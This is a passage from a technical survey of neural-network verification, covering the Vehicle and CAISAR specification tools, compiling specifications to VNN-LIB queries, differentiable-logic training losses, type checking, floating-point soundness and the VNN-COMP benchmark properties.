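The 1.25 looks arbitrary, but the other numbers determine it. Suppose the car was at position q one step ago and is at p now. It moved by p − q, which is the sum of its velocity and the wind. If the controller now changes the velocity by c and the wind shifts by d, the car moves by p − q + c + d and ends up at 2p − q + c + d. The condition means that c = −2a + b + r, where r is smaller than 1.25 in size. Since a and b are just p and q plus the sensor errors, the positions cancel:

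next position = r + d − 2 × (error in a) + (error in b)

The size of the right-hand side is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, which is exactly half the width of the road. With any looser bound on the controller, some combination of wind and sensor errors could push the car off the road.

Because the next position is within 3 metres of the middle, the next reading is within 3.25, and the condition applies again. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, with no wind at first, therefore never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues' Agda proof likewise goes step by step along the sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors. It contains no reference to a neural network and holds for any controller that meets the condition. One such controller computes −2a + b, so the task doesn't require a network. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the example is a toy, chosen because the whole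 proof fits in a paper.

### From metres to verifier queries

The network in the example has three layers and receives readings that e has rescaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1:

x₀ = (a + 4) / 8 and x₁ = (b + 4) / 8

Vehicle has to restate the solution property with x₀, x₁ and the network's output y₀ in place of a and b. The limits on the readings are easy: 3.25 becomes 7.25 / 8 = 0.90625, and −3.25 becomes 0.75 / 8 = 0.09375. For the condition itself, Vehicle solves the two equations, which gives a = 8x₀ − 4 and b = 8x₁ − 4, and substitutes:

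y₀ + 2a − b = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8 − 8x₁ + 4 = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4

This has to lie between −1.25 and 1.25. Adding 4 throughout gives

2.75 < y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

A counterexample breaks one side or the other, so there are two queries. Both contain the four limits on the inputs, and they differ in the last line. Daggitt and colleagues print them as follows:

```
x0 >= 0.09375                     x0 >= 0.09375
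x0 <= 0.90625                     x0 <= 0.90625
x1 >= 0.09375                     x1 >= 0.09375
x1 <= 0.90625                     x1 <= 0.90625
16.0x0 - 8.0x1 + y0 <= 2.75       -16.0x0 + 8.0x1 - y0 <= -5.25
```

If neither query has a solution, the network meets the condition in metres. A mistake in these numbers would be hard to spot, but a user of Vehicle doesn't normally see them.

Vehicle also translates solutions of the query back into readings in metres. Suppose a badly trained network outputs −2 for the inputs x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.5. Then 16 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.5 − 2 = 6, which is more than 5.25, so the query on the right has a solution. Vehicle reports these inputs as readings of 2 metres now and 0 metres before. The car has just moved 2 metres to one side, and the controller has not corrected enough.

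Vehicle's introductory tutorial contains a real example of this. It uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks are the field's oldest benchmark, and checks that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Vehicle finds a counterexample with the other aircraft about 1,800 metres away and speeds of 980 and 960. The counterexample's heading is 3.0999973 radians, but the precondition requires at least 3.10. The point is therefore just outside the specified region, by a small enough margin that rounding would explain it.

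The tutorial's comments give the speeds in metres per second, but that unit is probably wrong, because it would mean both aircraft are flying at nearly three times the speed of sound. No compiler can detect such a mistake, because the comment isn't part of the formula, but an aviation expert who reads the specification could.

### The compilation algorithm

In the car example, the algebra takes a few lines. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives an algorithm for specifications in general. The difficulty is that a VNN-LIB query may only contain variables for the inputs and outputs of networks. A compiler that targets SMT-LIB can declare a variable for a distance in metres and add an equation that links it to the network's input, but one that targets VNN-LIB has to eliminate the distance.

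Their small example asks whether there are two positive numbers a₀ and a₁ for which f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) > 0. The compiler works through these steps:

1. It simplifies the logic. It pushes every "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, so that "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". It turns "for all x, C" into a search for an x that violates C, and makes a note to reverse the answer. If it meets a "for all" inside a "there exists", it stops with an error.
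2. It replaces each use of a network with fresh variables. Here f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) becomes y, and the compiler records the equations x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.
3. It solves these equations for the author's variables: a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁) and a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁).
4. It substitutes the solutions, which eliminates a₀ and a₁. The question is now whether some input has 0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0, 0.5(x₀ − x₁) > 0 and y > 0.
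5. It looks for uses of the same network that must have equal inputs and merges them. A specification that mentions f(a) twice would otherwise make the verifier analyse two copies of the network, which can increase its running time exponentially.
6. It writes out the queries, together with a tree that records how to combine the answers.

The tree is necessary because one specification can produce many queries. Its inner nodes are "and" and "or", and each leaf contains one or more queries. The car's tree is a single leaf with two queries and a note that the property holds only if neither has a solution. If an author joins two such properties with "and", the tree has an "and" node with two leaves, and the specification holds when both properties do.

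Steps 3 and 4 only work if an algebraic solver can recover the author's variables from the network's inputs. If the solver finds no expression for a variable, that variable cannot appear in the query, and the compiler reports an error. The algorithm accepts any solver, so the conversions it can handle depend on which one the developers choose. A solver for linear equations can undo scaling and shifting, which covers most normalisation, but not a conversion that squares a speed before passing it to the network. A solver for quadratic equations could undo the squaring, but the solution contains a square root, and few verifiers accept the non-linear constraints that may result. In the terms used above, such a specification is unsupported rather than undefinable, because its author can easily write it down.

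Even linear conversions can be slow. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, takes on the order of n³ steps for n variables in the worst case, or about 480 million steps for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The compiler usually avoids this by treating a whole image as one variable. If a specification applies the network to "image + perturbation", the compiler solves one equation between images, and solves for individual pixels only if that fails.

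Daggitt and colleagues measured compilation time on an ordinary laptop processor. All ten ACAS Xu properties compiled into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity (the output never falls when the input rises), compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, which they varied from 100 to 6,000. No compiler can do fundamentally better, because the length of the queries grows in the same way. When the team forced the compiler to solve for every element separately, robustness specifications became impractical even for fairly small networks. These times exclude verification, which may still take hours.

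### CAISAR rewrites the network

CAISAR handles the same mismatch by moving part of the formula into the network, rather than rewriting the formula to fit the network as Vehicle does. An ONNX file describes a graph of operations, which can include addition, subtraction and division, so CAISAR can turn arithmetic in a specification into extra nodes of the graph.

Alberti and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that uses a network nn₁ twice and feeds one of the results into a network nn₂, together with a slightly changed input:

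nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

CAISAR builds a new network nn₃ that takes x₀, x₁ and ε as inputs, contains copies of nn₁ and nn₂, and performs the two additions. The verifier then only has to check nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0. For the car, the same method would produce a network that takes the two readings in metres, rescales them, runs the controller and adds 2a − b. The verifier would check whether this network's output ever leaves the range from −1.25 to 1.25.

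This approach avoids inverting e because the author's variables become the inputs of the new network. But verifiers must then handle unusual graphs, which they often do badly. Alberti and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu properties twice, once with inputs normalised beforehand and once with physical quantities and the normalisation inside the network. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties with normalised inputs but only two with physical ones, and timed out on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers both times on seven properties and crashed on the other three in the second check because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files. Marabou could not run the edited networks because it lacks an operation they need.

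The failures with Marabou's Python version were more worrying. It reported counterexamples to three of the properties in physical units, where none should exist. It also reported one for a normalised property that Marabou itself had proved, so graph editing cannot be the only cause. Alberti and colleagues suggest that the failures may arise because CAISAR's specifications use double-precision numbers while the networks use single-precision ones.

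Part of the slowdown comes from how CAISAR edits the graph. It splits the input vector into single numbers, whereas verifiers run fastest on large blocks. Alberti and colleagues regard it as an open question how much of a specification should go into the network. Editing the graph also means that the verifier no longer checks the file that runs in the product, which Daggitt and colleagues list as a drawback of merging networks.

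### Output for proof assistants

Besides queries, Vehicle generates proof-assistant code so that the proof about the road can use the network's property. The Agda version declares the controller as a function with no definition, because the network would be too large to load. The code replaces a proof of the controller's condition with an instruction to check, with a call to Vehicle, whether the verifier has confirmed that condition.

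Agda may check a file several times a minute while someone is working on it, so rerunning a verifier each time would be impractical. Vehicle therefore stores the verifier's results in a file along with a hash of the network, a short code that changes whenever the network does. If someone retrains the controller, the hash no longer matches, and the proof about the road fails until Vehicle has verified the new network.

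Here Agda accepts Vehicle's result without checking it, and Vehicle does the same with the verifier's. A bug in either Vehicle or the verifier could therefore produce a false theorem about the car. Daggitt and colleagues want verifiers to supply certificates that the proof assistant can check, and other researchers have shown that checking such certificates is feasible. Daggitt and colleagues report Agda proofs that the queries and training losses are equivalent to the specification, but they have no such proof for the proof-assistant output. The general elimination algorithm has only an informal soundness argument so far, with a full formal proof left for future work.

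### Turning truth into a training loss

Fitting the training data well is rarely enough to make a network satisfy a specification, so Vehicle's remaining output helps train the network to satisfy it. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss. A formula that is only true or false doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so a differentiable logic replaces it with a number that measures how false the formula is and changes smoothly with the weights.

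For the car, Vehicle first separates the limits on the readings from the condition on the controller. The limits on the readings define the region in which the training software searches for bad inputs, and the condition becomes the loss. One simple translation turns a comparison u ≤ v into the difference u − v, which is positive when the comparison is false. In the earlier failure, the controller's output plus 2a − b was 2. The upper limit of 1.25 on this sum contributes 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. The lower limit contributes −1.25 − 2 = −3.25, so the network satisfies that limit by a margin of 3.25.

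A version of "and" must combine the two numbers. The maximum, here 0.75, is the obvious choice because a conjunction is only as true as its falsest part, but it leaves out every other part. Suppose a digit classifier should score "7" above every other digit, but "1" exceeds it by 0.5 and "9" exceeds it by 0.4. The loss then does not depend on the score for "9", so a training step may lower the score for "1" while raising the score for "9".

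DL2, one of the first differentiable logics for machine learning, avoids this problem but has another. Its loss is zero exactly when the formula is true, so a network that barely satisfies the condition gets the same loss as one that satisfies it easily, and a search for nearby violations has no gradient to follow. Zero loss guarantees that the formula is true, but the loss rarely reaches exactly zero in practice. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) objects that a yes-or-no notion of satisfaction cannot explain why reducing the loss should help at all.

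Some loss is unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation on the real numbers has all three properties desirable in a numerical "and": "A and A" has the same value as A, the grouping of conditions does not matter, and improving any one part always improves the whole.

Quantitative linear logic gives up the feature that matters least in training, that "A and A" equals A. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, define "and" as

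a and b = (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

where a and b are the losses of the two parts and p is a positive number that sets how closely the result follows the maximum. With p = 5, the losses 0.5 and 0.4 combine to about 0.59, and 62% of the training signal goes to the larger and 38% to the smaller. As p grows, the formula approaches the maximum. "A and A" differs from A by (log 2)/p, about 0.14 for p = 5.

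That difference matters when losses are near zero. Two true conditions with losses of −0.1 each combine to +0.04, which would count as false. The matching formula for "or" errs in the other direction, so two false conditions with losses of +0.1 each combine to −0.04, which would count as true. The sign of the loss reliably shows whether a condition is true only in the limit where "and" is the exact maximum and "or" the exact minimum, so the exact version is used for testing and the smooth one for training.

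Capucci and colleagues also give a meaning to the values in between. They define a proof system in which every proof has a numerical strength, and show that a formula with loss L is provable to degree e⁻ᴸ. A loss of 0 corresponds to degree 1 and a loss of 0.75 to about 0.47, so a lower loss always means the formula is better satisfied. The theorem covers formulas without quantifiers, evaluated at one input. A search procedure outside the logic handles the "for all", and it may miss the worst input.

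Flinkow and colleagues tested whether the new logic makes networks easier to verify. They trained small image classifiers with several differentiable logics, attacked them with a standard search for counterexamples, and then ran Marabou through Vehicle with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Training method | Digits: survived attack | Digits: verified | Clothing and footwear: verified |
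|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| DL2 | 70% | 10% | 31% |
| Gödel fuzzy logic, which uses the exact minimum and maximum | 95% | 0% | not in the main results |
| Quantitative linear logic | 68% | 46% | 87% |

The digit classifiers had to rank the correct digit highest for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The other classifiers had to avoid confusing clothes with shoes for changes of up to 0.1. The networks trained with Gödel logic survived 95% of attacks, but Marabou could not verify a single image, which is a reason not to rely on attacks.

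The gain from quantitative linear logic is large on these two tasks but uneven. The 46% has a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. On a third task, which used pictures of dice, quantitative linear logic verified 15% and the next best logic 11%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Accuracy on the digits fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.1%. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative and have no proven bound that links a low loss to successful verification, so a network trained this way still has to go through the verifier.

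### Inputs that encode nothing

All of these tools assume that the vectors in a query represent something in the problem space. This holds for the car, since every number between 0 and 1 is a possible position. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. A network takes the answer to a yes-or-no question as an input, and e encodes "Yes" and "No" as 0.0 and 1.0. If the specification lets this input take any value from 0 to 1, it also covers values such as 0.005 and 0.97, which encode neither answer.

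If the verifier proves the property over the whole interval, the property holds for both real answers. But the verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97 even if the network behaves perfectly on "Yes" and "No", and Vehicle cannot translate 0.97 back into an answer. Training for such a property also wastes effort on inputs that will never occur.

An author can exclude the meaningless values by adding the condition that the input is 0 or 1. The verifier then has two cases to consider for each yes-or-no question, so a form with 20 questions has 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. The author also has to remember to add the condition, because "for all" in the core language of Vehicle's compiler ranges over tensors of numbers, which can hold 0.97 as well as 1. This condition is easy to write, but nobody has a formula that separates the vectors of meaningful sentences or photographs from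 the rest.

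## What the type systems check

Programming languages use types to catch many mistakes that are simpler than a forgotten condition on a yes-or-no input. A type is a label for an expression, such as "number", "truth value" or "list of two numbers", and each language has rules about which types can go together. A type checker applies these rules to the text and rejects ill-formed expressions, such as the sum of a number and a truth value, before anything runs. According to the Vehicle manual page *Type checking a specification*, the check doesn't depend on which networks, datasets or parameters the user will supply. An author can therefore check a specification before anyone has trained the network.

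### Shapes

In the alarm specification, Vehicle's declaration `f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]` gives the number of inputs and outputs. A type that contains a value, like the 2 and the 1 here, is a dependent type. Suppose the author counts from one instead of zero and writes:

```
alarmRobust = forall x . near x => f x ! 1 <= -0.5
```

The network's only output is at position 0, but the line uses position 1. Vehicle rejects the line because a position in a tensor with d entries must be less than d. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the same mistake would produce the variable Y_1, and the file alone wouldn't reveal the mistake because it doesn't state how many outputs the network has.

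Shapes also limit what an author can combine. If x is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, then x ! 3 is a row of 28 numbers and x ! 3 ! 5 is the brightness of a single pixel. Daggitt and colleagues' typing rules for the compiler's core language require both sides of a sum or comparison to have the same shape, so an author can't accidentally add a row to a whole image. In the digit specification that Cordeiro and colleagues print, a label has the type `Index 10`, which contains the numbers 0 to 9. The images and labels also have the same declared length n, so a file of 100 images can't be used with a file of 99 labels.

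VNN-LIB 2.0 also checks positions and requires one for every dimension, so it rejects x ! 3 if x has more than one dimension. CAISAR's language has no dependent types, so the length of x is written as a condition in the alarm goal. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that putting dimensions into the types could prevent common runtime errors.

### Kinds of number

Every variable in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query has an element type, such as float32 or int16 (16-bit whole numbers). Arithmetic and comparisons only work between values of the same type. The constant 0.5 can be a float32 but not an int16, so a query can't require an int16 pixel coordinate to be at most 0.5. Roy and colleagues note that some mixtures, such as adding a float16 to a float32, would be harmless, but the standard doesn't currently allow them.

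This strictness limits what an author can specify about quantised networks. The isomorphic-to declaration lets two networks have different element types, but if one returns float32 numbers and the other float16, no assertion can compare their outputs. For example, "the outputs differ by at most 0.125" is ill-typed. An author can still require both networks to choose the same class by comparing the scores within each network.

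Element types matter because computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a small example: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 16,777,217. It is easy to turn this into a network:

n = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)
y = n − 16,777,216

In exact real arithmetic, the network computes y = x for every positive x, so a verifier can prove that y ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ 1. In float32, the network outputs 0 for the input 1, so it violates the property when it runs, even though the proof is correct.

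Ordinary training wouldn't produce such weights, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found failures in networks trained in a standard way to be robust. The networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to prove or refute every robustness claim, and looked for inputs where rounding could tip the balance:

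1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Dimming it further by less than one part in ten million made the certificate disappear.
2. They used the verifier to find the altered image, within the permitted distance, on which the correct class had almost the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels until the running network misclassified it.

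The resulting images are within the permitted distance in both single and double precision, so they are true counterexamples to the certificate. Jia and Rinard found such images for several of PyTorch's methods of computing the same convolution layer, on both CPUs and GPUs. Each method rounds differently, so each needs its own search. Jia and Rinard also proved that borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some image of a class and doesn't assign every image to that class.

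Requiring the correct class to lead by more than the rounding error would exclude these borderline cases, but Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning cannot fix the problem, especially if an attacker supplies the network. Szász and colleagues built such networks, with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of the computer's additions. A network can therefore be harmless in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs on one system. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the proof then applies to a network computed without rounding, and deployed networks round.

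Even at a fixed precision, the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore treat a deployed network as having a set of possible outputs, and require the property to hold for all of them. They know of no verifier that is sound in this sense. The type float32 determines which numbers can be represented, but neither it nor ONNX specifies the order of additions. VNN-LIB's semantics gives each model a single function, so whoever defines ONNX formally will have to choose an order, even if the hardware doesn't follow it. Integer sums don't depend on the order, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that mainstream verifiers such as Marabou aren't designed for integers.

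Roy and colleagues added the type `real` so that verifiers that ignore rounding would still count as compliant. By using it, a query's author accepts the risk from rounding. A query must use `real` everywhere or nowhere. In a real-valued query, the network's shapes still have to match the declaration, but its own number types no longer matter. Such a query can therefore compare a float32 network with its float16 version and still be well-typed, but it ignores the rounding that distinguishes them. The `real` type doesn't make the proof any more reliable, but readers of the query can see from it that the proof is about real arithmetic. Vehicle always uses the real-valued reading. Daggitt and colleagues consider it an open problem how best to account for the 4 to 32 bits that deployed networks use.

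### Which specifications a verifier can handle

A specification can have the right shapes and number types and still be unsupported, because it contains alternating quantifiers or a product of variables. Both can be hard to spot when the parts are far apart in a long file. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, use a second round of type checking to find them. Their example, without its type declarations, has three lines:

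```
inRange y = exists x . f x == y
zeroAndOne = inRange 0 and inRange 1
surjective = forall y . inRange y
```

The first line defines what it means for the network to be able to output y. The second requires that the network can output 0 and 1, and the third requires that it can output every number. An ordinary type system accepts all three lines.

For the second round, Vehicle replaces the type "truth value" with a family of more detailed types that record which quantifiers an expression contains. "Parallel" means that it contains both kinds but neither is inside the other, so the compiler can split it into separate queries. The new label depends on the old one and on what the author adds:

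| Label of the expression | After adding `forall` | After adding `exists` | After adding `not` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quantifiers | For all | There exists | No quantifiers |
| There exists | Alternating | There exists | For all |
| For all | For all | Alternating | There exists |
| Parallel | Alternating | Alternating | Parallel |
| Alternating | Alternating | Alternating | Alternating |

In the first line, the comparison `f x == y` has no quantifiers, and adding `exists` changes its label to "there exists". The second line joins two such expressions with "and" and keeps the label, so Vehicle can compile it into a search for inputs a and b with f(a) = 0 and f(b) = 1. The third line applies `forall` to an expression labelled "there exists", so the label becomes "alternating" and Vehicle cannot compile it.

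Each label also includes a record of where its quantifiers came from. For the label "alternating", this record serves as a proof that the specification falls outside the supported class, and Vehicle turns the proof into an error message. For these three lines, the message would state that the inner quantifier is the `exists` in line 1, that the call to inRange in line 3 returned it, and that it alternates with the `forall` in line 3. The author doesn't have to write these labels or know that they exist.

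A search for the words `forall` and `exists` wouldn't be enough. The formula "forall y . not forall x . f x != y" contains only `forall`, but it means the same as the third line. Conversely, a quantifier over the five positions of a vector is harmless, because the compiler can write out all five cases.

Products work in a similar way. Every number has the label "constant", "linear" or "non-linear". Multiplying by a constant leaves the other number's label unchanged, but multiplying two linear numbers gives a non-linear one. A function that squares its argument is therefore acceptable when the argument is a constant.

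The alternatives have drawbacks. Some languages have no `exists` at all, which guarantees that nobody writes the third line but also makes the harmless second line impossible. The general solver Z3 expands all definitions first and then checks the result, so it can report that a quantifier is unsupported but not which line of the original caused it. The type-based method has a weakness too, because it sometimes objects to a specification that is fine. In

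```
forall x . [x * x, 0] ! 1 <= 1
```

the expression picks the second entry of the list, which is always 0, but the checker sees the product and labels the whole list non-linear. Daggitt and colleagues suggest running the check only after compilation has failed, so that it never blocks a valid specification and at worst gives an inaccurate explanation. Vehicle's manual likewise describes the two extra type systems, `Linearity` and `Polarity`, as ways to diagnose errors.

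These labels detect a lack of tool support, which can change as tools improve. The newer compilation algorithm already accepts non-linear constraints for the few verifiers that can handle them.

### A property as a type

Types can also contain whole properties. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as {x : Real | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1} for the numbers between 0 and 1. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that local robustness has this form, with the precondition refining the network's input type and the postcondition its output type. For the alarm:

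f : {x : Tensor Real [2] | near x} → {y : Tensor Real [1] | y ! 0 ≤ −0.5}

The two-neuron network has this type for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.1. Checking the type is exactly as hard as verifying the property, but the new notation saves work when people connect components. If a sensor's output type is the range from −3.25 to 3.25 and a controller accepts that range, a checker can confirm that they are compatible without analysing the controller again.

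Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally use one dependently typed language for the training software, the network and the specification. If a specification in that language relied on the laws of real numbers, nobody could pair it with a floating-point implementation, because the required proof that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c would fail. But every numerical library would also need a proof, and checking such rich types efficiently is still difficult. For the near future, they recommend keeping the existing tools and formally specifying the interfaces between them.

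### Well-typed and wrong

None of these checks would detect that an author has named the wrong output. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has five outputs, one for each piece of advice. Suppose "clear of conflict" is at position 0 and the author writes 1. Vehicle would reject position 5 because it is out of range, but it would accept 1. The verifier might then prove that the network never advises a certain turn, even though the property is named "never clear of conflict".

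A wrong constant can do more damage. The car's software scales a reading a to (a + 4) / 8. As the road runs from −3 to 3, an author might easily write (a + 3) / 6 in the specification. Both formulas turn a real number into a real number, and both are linear. From the wrong one, Vehicle would derive the condition

1.75 < y₀ + 12x₀ − 6x₁ < 4.25

A network that computes y₀ = 4.2 − 12x₀ + 6x₁ satisfies the specification everywhere, since the sum in the middle is always 4.2. If the car's software scaled readings as the specification does, the controller would output 1.2 − 2a + b, which is safe. Because the software uses 4 and 8, the controller outputs 1.2 − 1.5a + 0.75b. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with a perfect sensor and no wind, and the wind then shifts by 1 at every step, the car's next three positions are 1, 2.7 and 3.3 metres, and the last is off the road. The theorem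 that the car stays on the road is still true, but it applies only to a car whose software divides by 6.

Types for units would catch some mistakes of this kind. If the network accepted only scaled numbers, a checker could reject a specification that passes it metres directly or adds metres to feet. It would not catch wrong constants, because (a + 3 metres) / (6 metres) has no units, just like the correct formula. It would also miss a wrong unit that the author declares consistently. Strict unit checking would also reject the car's correct steering condition, which adds a change in velocity to two distances. The condition is numerically correct because each time step has length 1, but the author would have to write that factor explicitly.

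Named labels would help with the outputs. In the digit specification, `Label` is another name for `Index 10`, so the type checker accepts any number from 0 to 9. A type with five named pieces of advice would let authors write "clear of conflict" in every property and give its position among the outputs once. A mistake in the position could then occur in only one place, where a reader would know to look. Cordeiro and colleagues make a similar point about their ideal language, in which an author would have to state every change of representation as an explicit conversion. They say the conversions would still contain the hard part of the proof.

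Training software could save the scaling constants and the order of the outputs alongside the network, so that a compiler could compare them with the specification. This would catch both the wrong position and the division by 6. It would not show whether the people who labelled the training data used "clear of conflict" correctly.

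## The properties people have written

The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, are a good public record of the specifications people have written. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance combines one network, one property and a time limit. In 2020, the first year, most benchmarks were image classifiers, and the VNN-COMP repository lists the ACAS Xu aircraft networks as the exception. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, including some for power grids, database software and malware detection. The 2026 round had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances.

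### Counting the 2026 benchmarks

The table sorts the 2026 instances by kind of property, based on the proposers' descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The two benchmarks in the comparisons row, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, have no descriptions yet, so their classification is based on their names.

| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Instances | Share | Largest network (parameters) |
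|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness to changed pixels | 8 | 975 | 27% | 138 million |
| Local robustness to reworded sentences, camera movement or slanted digits | 3 | 1,252 | 35% | 7.4 million |
| Rules from a particular domain | 4 | 336 | 9% | 68 million |
| Stability and safety of controllers | 2 | 92 | 3% | 4,000 |
| Comparisons of runs or networks | 2 | 100 | 3% | not given |
| Several kinds in one benchmark | 3 | 376 | 10% | 37 million |
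| Artificial tests of verifiers | 3 | 192 | 5% | 67 million |
| No description | 5 | 295 | 8% | 1.8 million, where given |

Local robustness makes up 62% of the instances, and would make up about 75% if every unclear case were also robustness. The share falls from 62% to 45% without safeNLP, a benchmark on reworded sentences that contributes 1,080 instances. Counted by benchmark, robustness accounts for 11 of 30, compared with 10 of 25 the year before.

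The second row shows that "a small change" can be a small camera movement rather than a small change to each pixel. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera in a room moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the classifier must still recognise the object in view. The proposers set each pixel's input limits to the darkest and brightest values it can reach during the movement. The region contains every image the moving camera could take, but also many that it could not, because the pixels may vary independently.

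Excluding the artificial tests, the networks range from a drone controller with 275 parameters to the image classifier VGGNet-16, with 138 million. VGGNet-16 has only 18 instances, some of which allow a single pixel to change. The winning verifier, α-β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, or 94%. That figure does not measure how easy robustness is to verify in general, because benchmark proposers select their instances. For example, the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify.

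### Rules for aircraft, pictures and power grids

ACAS Xu has 45 networks with 300 neurons each, and it gives whichever of the five pieces of advice has the lowest score. The ten properties date from 2017, when Katz and colleagues published the verifier Reluplex. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

Property 3, the one that Vehicle's tutorial checks, concerns an intruder directly ahead and approaching. In physical units, its precondition is:

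- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is at most 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) to either side of straight ahead.
- Its heading relative to the network's own aircraft is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on.
- The network's own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. In the competition's VNN-LIB file, 1,500 feet appears as −0.3035 and 980 feet per second (about 1,075 km/h) appears as 0.3.

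The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet or pass in less than a second. The property therefore rules out one piece of bad advice late in the encounter. It doesn't require any particular turn or cover the earlier period, when a turn would help most. All ten properties together are still far from defining good advice.

Some properties depend on a quantity that no known formula can calculate from the network's output. The cGAN benchmark concerns a network that generates camera images of a car at a requested distance. The property should require the car to appear at that distance, but nobody has a formula for calculating the distance from the pixels. The benchmark therefore includes a second network that estimates the distance, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. This second network is a stand-in predicate, so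 a proof establishes only what it outputs, and the car could still appear at the wrong distance.

The rules for power grids come from physics. The ml4acopf benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run a grid cheaply. The benchmark's properties limit how far the prediction may violate four kinds of constraint, such as the maximum flow on a line. The constraints are precise, but the proposers adjusted the permitted violation and the range of inputs according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This makes the benchmark a good test for verifiers, but a grid operator would have to choose the limit on other grounds.

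### Stability and safety of controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so people want guarantees about its behaviour over time. They usually reduce such a guarantee to a property of a single step, as in the proof that the car stays on the road.

For stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which assigns every state a number that works like stored energy. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If every step reduces V, the system approaches the target. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark checks this for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its instances cover randomly chosen rings of states, and the condition has roughly this form:

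∀x: c₁ < V(x) < c₂ ⇒ V(next(x)) < V(x)

Here next(x) is the state one step after x. A real drone's motion involves sines and cosines, so next(x) is computed by a small ReLU network trained to imitate that motion. The proof applies to this network, and someone still has to bound how far it differs from the real drone.

The cersyve benchmark checks safety with a certificate h, a network that marks a set of states by giving them a value of zero or less. There are two conditions:

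∀x: h(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ x is a permitted state
∀x: h(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(next(x)) ≤ 0

The second condition ensures that a system that starts in the marked set never leaves it, and the first ensures that the system is then always in a permitted state. Both conditions must hold over the whole range of states, whereas a robustness property covers only inputs near one example. Checking the whole range takes a lot of computation, and cersyve's systems have only two to six state variables.

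### Comparing two runs

A single encounter is enough to violate Property 3. A violation of a hyperproperty consists of several runs, each of which may look fine alone. Researchers call it a k-safety property if k runs are always enough to show a violation. Suppose a network f(a, b) is positive when it prefers a to b. The requirement that its preferences be consistent is a 3-safety property, since a violation needs three comparisons:

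∀a, b, c: f(a, b) > 0 and f(b, c) > 0 ⇒ f(a, c) > 0

Most of the hyperproperties that people have written for networks need two runs. Monotonicity in input i means that raising this input, with all others unchanged, never lowers the output:

∀x, x′: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The NN4Sys benchmark requires a form of monotonicity from networks that estimate how many rows of a database match a search. Loosening a search's conditions can't reduce the number of matching rows, so it shouldn't lower the estimate.

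Individual fairness, in its simplest form, means that changing a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity never changes the decision. If a is the attribute and x everything else about a person, then

∀x, a, a′: decision(x, a) = decision(x, a′)

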